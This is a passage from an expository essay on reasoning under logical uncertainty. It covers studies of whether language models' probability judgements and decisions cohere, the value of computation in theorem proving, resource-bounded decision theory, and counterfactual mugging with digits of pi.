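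If this model is right, much of the inconsistency is easy to correct. An event with a true chance of 0.05 gets an average report of 1.5/12 = 0.125, which would lead someone to take a precaution that is only worth taking above 0.1. Anyone who knows *n* and β can undo this distortion, but random variation between samples remains, and only more samples will reduce it.

### Do the answers of language models fit together?

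People already consult language models, which are limited reasoners, for probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models' judgements broke the laws of probability in much the same ways as people's. GPT-4's repeated answers also varied most in the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the sampling explanation may apply to the models too.

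The most thorough recent test of such contradictions is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). It showed fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in certain ranges. It asked 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. A program then computed the largest profit per unit staked that an opponent could guarantee by betting against the answers.

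In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a moderate fall, 0.3833 to a moderate rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. An opponent who sells the model a ticket on "one or the other" and buys separate tickets on the fall and the rise from it, all at the model's prices, gains 0.0334 whatever happens. That is about 0.011 per unit on three units of stake. The gain per unit also equals the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, measured by the answer that moves most. Here, each of the three moves by about 0.011.

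The contradictions averaged 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. In a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with a prize of 100, an agent would lose at most about 0.2 on average from contradictions of the first size and about 20 from the second, judged by the nearest coherent probabilities. It could ignore the smaller loss in most decisions, but not the larger one.

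Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Putting all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all the incoherence. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same all five times. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", often increased the incoherence, and some changes to the context increased it tenfold. An agent that uses such a model should therefore ask related questions together and leave out everything that doesn't bear on them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that answers from separate conversations often violated basic laws of probability, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation.

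The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than coherence, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. High coherence alone is a poor reason to trust a model. On the benchmark *JevBench* (2026), a model that gives every possible answer the same probability, whatever the question, scores 89.4 for coherence but is no more accurate than chance. Making a model's probabilities more equal moves its coherence score towards 89.4, so a designer could raise a low score just by making the answers less informative.

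*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on the law of total probability, which matters when a reasoner breaks a problem into cases. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a source is careful, 0.9 that its report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that the report is true if the source is careless. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, using 1,590 prompts per model, and compared the direct answer for the report with the calculated one. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less coherent than these two.

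Most of these gaps came from questions that described the evidence in words or involved a chain of claims. When the prompt stated all the probabilities and left only a calculation, the average gap was close to zero for every model. These questions are the most like uncertainty about mathematics, but their calculations were short enough for the models to finish.

An agent can also compute the gap without knowing the truth, and could use it to decide which answers need more work. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, and the direct answers with a large gap had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a small one. Part of this is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The agent can't always tell which of the two numbers to keep. When the gap was large, the calculated answer tended to be better for Gemini and the direct one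 for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Longer reasoning did not go with smaller gaps, either between models or when one model answered the same question in different wordings.

### Do the choices follow the answers?

An agent can have good probabilities and still not act on them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models for this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a model estimates how likely a student is to drop out and decides whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if its probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Each case came with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them.

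When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Reasoning first reduced this to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the models. Training on examples of the correct procedure reduced it further, though less reliably when the costs were described in new ways. Larger models can also produce such mismatches. The agent in Christiano's proposal avoids them because it takes only the probabilities from the reasoner and does the multiplication itself.

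That agent would still face the study's other problem. The models changed their probabilities when they saw the stakes, by much more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same. A designer can prevent this by asking for the probability before mentioning the stakes.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures a different mismatch, between a model's actions and the beliefs that researchers decode from the model. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average utility lost through this mismatch from 0.467 to 0.268. Reasoning therefore brought the actions closer to the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less certain.

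Stronger models show less of this problem. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions per case, some about probabilities and the rest about decisions, and tested whether a single hidden number for each case could predict all the responses. That number predicted the most capable models' responses well, and one plainly stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the responses combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

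But the probability a model states for a case can change each time it reasons about the case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model happened to produce. An agent that asks only once therefore gets an answer that depends partly on chance. It could reduce this effect by averaging the answers from several separate attempts.

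Choices can also contain information that the stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four medical tasks. They asked each model for the probability of an illness and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to give. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnosis carried some information about the patient's true condition beyond the stated probability, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the probability reduced the squared error of predictions by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

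The proof about calibrated answers applies only to decision rules that use nothing but the answer. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to a large group of patients, and 30 per cent of them are ill. In a separate session, it diagnoses the illness in a fifth of the group, and 70 per cent of that fifth are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. An agent that has only the 0.3 makes the same decision for all of them. If it also asked whether the model would diagnose the illness, it could use 0.7 for the patients with a diagnosis and 0.2 for the others. Both numbers would be calibrated, and the agent would treat more of the patients who need it.

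## When to stop computing, and which answers to act on

So far the agent has treated the reasoner's amount of computation as fixed, but often it could allow more. The reasoner that answered 0.7 for N after fifty trial divisions could keep dividing until it knew whether N is prime. The agent therefore has to decide when to stop and act. It may also have to decide whether to act on the latest answer, because an agent sometimes does better by sticking to what it believed before the calculation.

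### The value of computation

The value of a computation is the expected gain from making a better choice afterwards, minus the utility lost to the delay. If the agent acts now on its answer for N, it takes action 2, with an expected utility of 70. If it first divides N by the rest of the primes below 1,000, it will take action 2 if N is prime and action 1 if not. Under its present answer, the expected utility of doing this is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, before subtracting the loss from the delay. Finishing the divisions therefore gains 18, and the agent should do it if the delay loses less than that.

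The agent can also stop partway through the divisions. The next prime to try is 233, which divides roughly one in 200 of the numbers near a million that have no factor among the first fifty primes. If it divides N, the agent switches to action 1 and gets 60 instead of 0, so this division is worth about 0.30. A division by a prime near 800 is worth only about 0.14. If the delay from each division lowers utility by 0.2, the agent should stop when it reaches primes around 430 and act.

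In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz makes this trade-off explicit by dividing the value of an inference into what it contributes to the decision and what the person loses by waiting for it. In an emergency, a rough method can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis, even to someone who fully accepts expected utility theory.

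### Believing a theorem before the proof is complete

A theorem prover outputs nothing until it stops, but its progress is evidence. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, turned that evidence into a probability. They needed a prover whose remaining work they could measure, so they chose the matrix method, which looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false:

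1. The prover rewrites the premises and the negation of the conclusion as a list of clauses. Each clause contains several simple statements, at least one of which must be true.
2. It builds a path by picking one statement from each clause.
3. If it has picked both a statement and its negation, the path is closed. The prover drops it, along with every other path that begins the same way.
4. A complete path without a contradiction is open. It describes a counterexample, so the conclusion does not follow. If all the paths are closed, the conclusion is a theorem.

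Twenty clauses of three statements each have 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion. A contradiction within the first five clauses eliminates 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) of them at once. Since the total is fixed, the prover can track the share it has covered.

Let *w* be the statement that the conclusion follows, and let S be the observation that the prover has covered a certain share of the paths without finding an open one. If *w* is true, there are no open paths to find, so S has probability 1. Bayes's rule then gives

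P(*w* given S) = P(*w*) / (P(*w*) + P(S given not *w*) × (1 − P(*w*)))

Horvitz and Klein estimated the numbers on the right by running the prover on 750 random problems of this size, which used four symbols and their negations. Thirty per cent of the problems had no open path, so P(*w*) is 0.3. In 20 per cent of the others, the prover still hadn't found a counterexample after covering 40 per cent of the paths. At that point the probability that the conclusion follows is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68.

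Sorting the statements within each clause beforehand made the prover find open paths sooner. Only 8 per cent of the non-theorems then lasted to the same point, so the same amount of unsuccessful searching raised the probability to 0.84.

The problems used only four symbols, so a 16-row truth table would have settled any of them almost immediately. The answer of 0.68 is also calibrated only for problems from the same random source. In Horvitz and Klein's trials, the share of theorems ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on how they generated the problems. Conjectures that people submit also differ from random problems, because someone who submits a conjecture usually has a reason to think it is true.

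A more serious obstacle arises in first-order logic, which an agent needs for general statements about numbers and programs. There the search space can keep growing as the prover runs, so the share it has searched is unknown. Horvitz and Klein suggested estimating a probability distribution for the size of the space, but left this to later research.

### Acting or continuing the search

Suppose the agent can take 60 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 if the conclusion follows. The gamble is better when P(*w*) is above 0.6. After 40 per cent of the search the probability is 0.68, so an agent that had to act then would gamble, with an expected utility of 68.2.

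Horvitz and Klein decide whether to continue by comparing this with the expected utility of searching further, allowing for the chance that the prover finds an open path on the way. Suppose that 5 per cent (an invented figure) of non-theorems last until the prover has covered 70 per cent of the paths. The prover would then find an open path by that point for three quarters of the non-theorems that had lasted to 40 per cent.

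- The prover finds an open path with probability 0.318 × 0.75 = 0.239. The agent takes the 60.
- The prover finds none, with probability 0.761. The probability of *w* rises to 0.895 and the gamble is worth 89.5.

The average is about 82.5, a gain of 14.3. If the delay lowers utility by 2.5 for each tenth of the search, the total loss is at most 7.5, so the agent should continue. Suppose it reaches 70 per cent without finding an open path. Finishing the search would then gain only 0.105 × 60, or 6.3, while the delay would lose at least 6.7 on average, so the agent should gamble at this point rather than wait for the proof.

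An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Before the search begins, P(*w*) is 0.3 and the agent prefers the 60. Checking one path cannot change that preference, because the agent takes the 60 if the path is open, and the probability hardly moves if it is closed. So a single step seems worth nothing, although a complete search would raise the expected utility from 60 to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, before subtracting any loss from delay. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula that covers many steps, but it takes longer to compute.

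### A decision theory that charges for computation

An agent maximising expected utility can ignore the time and effort that thinking takes, or count them as part of the outcome. I. J. Good, who originated the idea of dynamic probability, argued in 1952 for counting them, and noted that a less good method may then be preferable.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build a general theory on this principle. Their agent chooses a program instead of an action. Its utility depends on what the program outputs and on the program's complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or even how hard the program is to find. The expected utility of a program M is

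Σ P(*s*) × U(*s*, output of M in *s*, complexity of M in *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *s* (the full version also includes the program's input).

In Halpern and Pass's first example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Most people would pass unless the number was easy to check. To represent a person's doubts about the answer, Halpern and Pass need impossible states like Lipman's, in which a composite number counts as prime. They also need states in which a program takes more or less time than it really does, because its running time is a mathematical fact too.

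A crude program can be a good choice. About 96 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are not prime, so if all of them are equally likely, a program that always answers "not prime" immediately wins about $925 on average.

The agent's problem depends on whether it picks the program before or after it sees the number. If it picks afterward, either the program that always answers "prime" or the one that always answers "not prime" must be correct. Both run instantly, so the agent's only problem is not knowing which to pick. If it has to pick one program for all numbers, there may be no fast program that is always right, and computation time becomes a real constraint.

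The theory can also assign a dollar value to information that only makes a calculation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, its combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. The chance of opening it is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about a dollar. Learning the first 20 digits would leave only 2²⁰ combinations to try, so those digits are worth nearly $1 million. The usual calculation gives them no value because they contain no information about the secret itself.

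Penalizing an agent for computation can make its conclusions depend on the order of its evidence. If processing each piece of evidence reduces its utility, the agent will stop once it is confident enough. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then receive the same evidence and become confident of opposite conclusions, because one stops before the evidence begins to favor the other conclusion. Similarly, the conclusions of a limited reasoner that stopped at a fixed level of confidence could depend on the order in which it tries its methods.

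Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, contrast this approach with an older one that limits an agent's computation but doesn't subtract anything from its utility for computing. The older approach fits a reasoner with a fixed limit. An agent that can extend its limit has to know how much utility it will lose by computing more, and have some idea of what it will gain.

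### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has a probability for events such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, but acknowledge that computing such probabilities may itself take substantial resources. Should the agent first work out whether computing them is worthwhile, and before that, whether working that out is worthwhile? Savage suspected in 1954 that any formal theory treating calculation as an act would end in "fruitless and endless regression".

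Hacking replied in 1967 that the higher levels soon stop mattering. A scientist may spend ten minutes deciding between an exact calculation and a quicker random simulation, either of which will take hours of computer time. She can ignore the time she spends deciding.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, turns this into a worked example. The scientist has to report whether there will be ice on the roads, which she thinks as likely as not. Reporting ice is worth 15 if she is right and −20 if she is wrong. Reporting no ice is worth 10 or −25. She has four plans:

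| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Report ice immediately | −2.5 |
| Try the exact calculation (cost 2.5, works 40 per cent of the time, then 90 per cent reliable) | −0.4 |
| Run a simulation (cost 2.5, 75 per cent reliable) | 1.25 |
| Find out whether the exact calculation will work (cost 1), then use it if so and simulate if not | 2.35 |

(The last two values follow from Icard's inputs. His own figures are lower because of arithmetic errors, but the last plan is best either way.) In this example, thinking about how to think is worthwhile. Icard's objection to Hacking is that nothing guarantees this in other cases, and an agent in a hurry can't draw up the table to find out.

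Icard also points out a contradiction in the idea of consulting a decision theory before every choice. Consulting it takes thought, and sometimes the theory implies that the agent should not think at all, as when a driver reaches a fork in the road at top speed. So the agent must make some choices without consulting the theory.

His solution is a reflex that takes little computation and determines only whether the agent thinks or acts. It runs before the agent deliberates and again after each step. The agent never deliberates about whether to run it, so the regress does not start. Between runs, the agent may think about anything, including how to think. The reflex could depend on a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake and how much time is left.

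Some evidence suggests that such simple controls work. In Icard's simulations, an agent that used a basic rule to decide how many random samples to draw before each choice outperformed every agent that always drew the same number, even with a penalty for using the rule. He also cites an Othello program by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that estimated the value of each further step of its search and was thirteen times as efficient as the standard method. Such estimates routinely differ from what the agent expects its later estimates to be, so control of computation also seems to work despite some inconsistency.

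The designer can also do the higher-level thinking in advance. MacFie fixes a limit on computation and asks for the best answers within it. He leaves the analysis to modellers and assumes they can always carry it out, because including their uncertainty would create a regress. Doing this thinking in advance seems the most practical answer for Christiano's agent. The designer can test several stopping rules on many past problems and install the best one, so the agent only has to apply it. None of these replies shows that the agent will stop at the best moment, but it can choose well even if it doesn't.

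### Counterfactual mugging

Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice, but Icard notes that this can fail when other agents react to what the agent knows. In Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong in 2009, a choice looks worse after the agent learns something.

Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent and Omega will never meet again.

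Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying only loses $100. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that anyone who could commit to paying in advance should do so. They disagree about someone who hears of the game only after the toss. An agent built to Dai's 2009 design pays, because it chooses a policy using its original probabilities. From the same earlier viewpoint, the trading agent should refuse the researcher's $100 million request.

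One commenter on Nesov's post objected that there could just as easily be a being that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. The best policy then depends on how likely the agent is to meet each being. With these stakes, paying is better if the chance of meeting the second being instead of Omega is below about one third. Another commenter replied that an agent that has met Omega and has no evidence of the other being should give Omega more weight.

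### A digit of pi as the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid in the even case. Before computing the digit, the agent gives a probability of 1/2 that it is even, so the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even. Its new answer is plainly better than the old one, so should it still act on the old one and pay?

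*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, gives an argument for paying. Suppose an agent that can't compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and must decide whether the successor will pay when it meets Omega. This amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the agent bets according to its probability answers, it will accept, and write a successor that pays despite finding the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. So if an agent computes the digit and then refuses to pay, its earlier self would have wanted to rewrite it.

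Paying is the better policy if the probability of an odd digit is above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent, so the argument does not depend on the early answer being exactly 1/2.

The case against paying begins with a difficulty in Omega's prediction. If the digit is odd and Omega runs the agent's program, the program will compute an odd digit and never reach the situation in which it has correctly found the digit to be even. Omega must therefore work out what the agent would do after verifying something false, and a commenter on the 2012 post argued that this question has no definite answer.

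Another commenter proposed using proof length to define it. If "the digit is even" leads to "the agent pays" by a much shorter proof than to "the agent refuses", Omega should predict that the agent would pay. This could work when computing the digit is much harder than reading the agent's policy. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both conclusions follow quickly from the false premise. Eisenstat's counterexamples also give reason to doubt that proof length identifies what would really happen.

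Another objection is that Omega might have known the digit when it chose the game. Omega cannot control a coin toss, but it could have chosen a digit it knew to be even. An agent that suspected this should not have answered 1/2. The objection does not apply if Omega cannot control the choice of digit, for instance because that choice is part of the program that describes the world.

When a coin lands tails, an agent with Dai's design learns which of the worlds on its list it is in, and it can still care about the others. But when it computes a digit, it learns that some of the worlds on the list were never possible. One commenter concluded that the agent should then re-evaluate the whole policy and refuse to pay. An agent that pays for the sake of the odd case gives up $100 for a world that contradicts arithmetic.

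The original coin is similar, however, because Nesov stipulates that it is deterministic, so heads was never a real possibility either. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post from 2009, asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. If that number measures only the agent's ignorance before the toss, an agent that pays in the coin case needs a reason to treat its ignorance about pi differently.

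### Which early answers would govern

Even if the agent should pay, it must not ignore its later answers in every problem. For example, a plain bet might win $100 if the digit is odd and lose $60 if it is even. Accepting immediately is worth $20 by the early answer, which gives odd a probability of 1/2. Computing the digit first and accepting only if it is odd is worth $50 by the same answer. The agent therefore does better by its early answer if it uses the later one, because nobody's behaviour depends on what it would have done if the digit had been odd instead of even, or the reverse.

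*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 LessWrong post based largely on ideas by its author and Christiano, looks for a rule that handles both cases. It calls the early probabilities a logical prior. This prior has to give some weight to inconsistent theories, such as arithmetic plus a false statement about a digit of pi. The post describes three attempts to construct such a prior.

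The first builds a theory by adding axioms at random, as long as the result has no short proof of a contradiction. It can get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation may each create a short proof of a contradiction.

In the second, each theory gets a score for how many simple consistency checks it passes, and a statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. A would imply B if "A and B" scored as well as A alone. But the usual axioms of arithmetic would then imply both their own consistency and their own inconsistency.

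The third attempt uses random proofs, with a probability that depends on their length. The probability of utility *u* given action *a* is the share of proofs that end in *u*, among valid proofs that start from "the agent takes *a*" and end in a statement about the utility. This gives usable numbers even if the theory is inconsistent. The agent can average the results from two theories, arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd", giving each half the weight.

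With these weights alone, the agent would still accept the plain bet without computing the digit. The post avoids this by having the agent choose which program to run next instead of which action to take. The best program for the plain bet computes the digit and then decides, while the best one for the mugging pays. The author thought this solved the problem but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

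The designers would still have to decide which answers are early enough to count. If they use answers from after the reasoner has computed the digit, the agent refuses to pay. If they use very early answers, the agent is bound by the output of a reasoner that has done little computation. For example, nothing guarantees that a logical inductor's prices are reasonable on any particular day. An error of a few percentage points about the digit would not matter, since any probability above 1 per cent leads to the same policy. But an agent that fixed its logical prior on a day when the prices were badly wrong could keep paying because of cases that it should have given almost no weight.
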